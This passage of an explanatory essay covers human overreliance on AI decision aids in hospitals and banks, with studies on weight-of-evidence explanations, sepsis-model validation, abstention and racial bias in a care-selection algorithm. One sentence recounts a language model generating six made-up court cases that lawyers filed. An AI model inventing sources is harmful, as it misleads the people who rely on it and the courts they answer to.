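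One way to calculate such evidence is

weight of evidence = log(share with the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ share with it if the hypothesis is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 10% of patients deteriorate, so the odds are 1 to 9. If fast breathing occurs in 60% of patients who deteriorate and 20% of those who don't, it triples the odds. If a normal temperature occurs in 40% of patients who deteriorate and 80% of those who don't, it halves the odds. A patient with both findings has odds of 1.5 to 9, or a risk of about 14%, provided the findings are independent within each group. The doctor can see which finding raises the risk and which lowers it, and can discount one she knows is out of date.

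Miller argues for the idea in his paper but does not test it. He, Thao Le and other colleagues later ran experiments on a version that used weight of evidence in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used this version made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation, but they also rejected slightly more good advice.

Showing both sides may not be enough if the software still recommends an answer. In Bansal's experiment with reviews, highlighting words that supported the opposite answer made no measurable improvement. Miller's approach also works only if users can think of the right possibilities and have time to compare them, so it probably suits specialists with difficult cases better than novices or people in a hurry.

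### When the user cannot check

For some outputs, the doctor can't tell whether the model is right however carefully she thinks, so her hospital has to do the checking before she sees the score. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that organisations encourage overreliance when they treat an AI as an authority, and that even skilled professionals accept plausible errors when they lack time to examine them.

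The first safeguard is to test the model on the hospital's own patients, because a doctor cannot discover how often it errs by reading the reasons for a single alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used commercial model meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan the model scored 0.63, where a coin toss would score 0.5. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert for 18% of all patients.

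The hospital also has to keep checking the model, because patients, equipment and treatments change. Suppose 400 patients in a year get a score of about 35%. About 140 of them should deteriorate. If only 80 do, the scores may have become too high, or staff may have acted on them and prevented 60 patients from deteriorating, in which case the model is working well. Comparing wards that use the score with similar wards that don't can help show which explanation is right.

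A model can also abstain, giving no output when its confidence is low. In the earlier example, it could withhold the 40 outputs marked 65% and show only the 60 marked 90%. The doctor would then see 6 wrong outputs instead of 20. She would also lose 26 right ones and have to judge those 40 patients without help, which would take four hours if each took six minutes.

Letting a model abstain has worked well in tests on past records. In *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham and colleagues trained a system to decide when to accept an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to clinicians. On data from British breast-cancer screening, the system produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But abstention doesn't prevent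 errors that a model makes with high confidence, and the pneumonia networks would probably have rated asthmatic patients as low risk with high confidence.

Independent auditors can find faults of that kind by looking at many cases together. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that selected American patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted how much patients would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The scores predicted cost reasonably well, so a test that compared them only with cost would have missed the problem.

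These safeguards improve the advice, or remove some of the worst of it, but they don't make anyone better at judging what remains. They help inexperienced and tired staff as much as anyone because they add no work at the bedside. But an organisation can use them as an excuse to cut the time it allows for review. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six made-up cases generated by a language model. Anyone could have looked the cases up, so the firm needed a rule requiring someone to check them and enough time to do it.

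### Two minutes and two days

An emergency physician has two minutes to decide whether a man with chest pain can go home, and a model estimates the man's risk of a heart attack. A complaints officer at a bank has two days to review a refused loan, which a model scored as too risky. The choices in this table are inferences from the results of the experiments above, none of which involved either job.

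| Remedy | Emergency physician | Complaints officer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Taps "low", "medium" or "high" after examining the patient, then sees the score | Decides from the documents, with the score and the refusal reasons hidden |
| Confidence display | One percentage, tested on the hospital's own patients | Of limited use, because the bank cannot test it properly on people it refused |
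| Questions about assumptions | No time | Asks what the model took for granted about this applicant |
| Evidence for and against | One line about a known weakness, if it applies | A full comparison, including evidence the model never received |
| Practice with feedback | Before the shift, on past patients | On past complaints, although people may dispute the right answer |

Deciding first adds almost no work for the physician, because he has to examine the patient anyway. A compulsory 30-second wait would take a quarter of his time. The known weakness he is shown might be that the model is unreliable when the pain began less than three hours ago, which he can check by asking the patient. If his decision differs from the model's output, he can keep the patient for another blood test to get new evidence. A needless test does much less harm than a missed heart attack.

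He still has no protection when he and the model make the same mistake. The hospital has to look for those cases afterwards by checking which patients it sent home came back with a heart attack.

The complaints officer can investigate the refusal itself. Suppose the file says that the applicant has lived at her address for five months, but her tenancy agreement shows three years. The officer can correct the file and run the model again. If the applicant now passes, the bank should also search for other people with the same error, most of whom will never have complained. If she still fails, the officer has to decide whether the reasons for the model's result outweigh the evidence in the documents. The officer's two days of careful review are wasted if the bank does not let her overturn the result, or if her manager counts every overturned refusal against her.

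She also has less chance than the physician to learn from her mistakes. If she upholds a refusal, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants who narrowly failed and see how many repay. Some would default, but without such a sample, neither the officer nor the model's developers can know how many refusals were mistakes.
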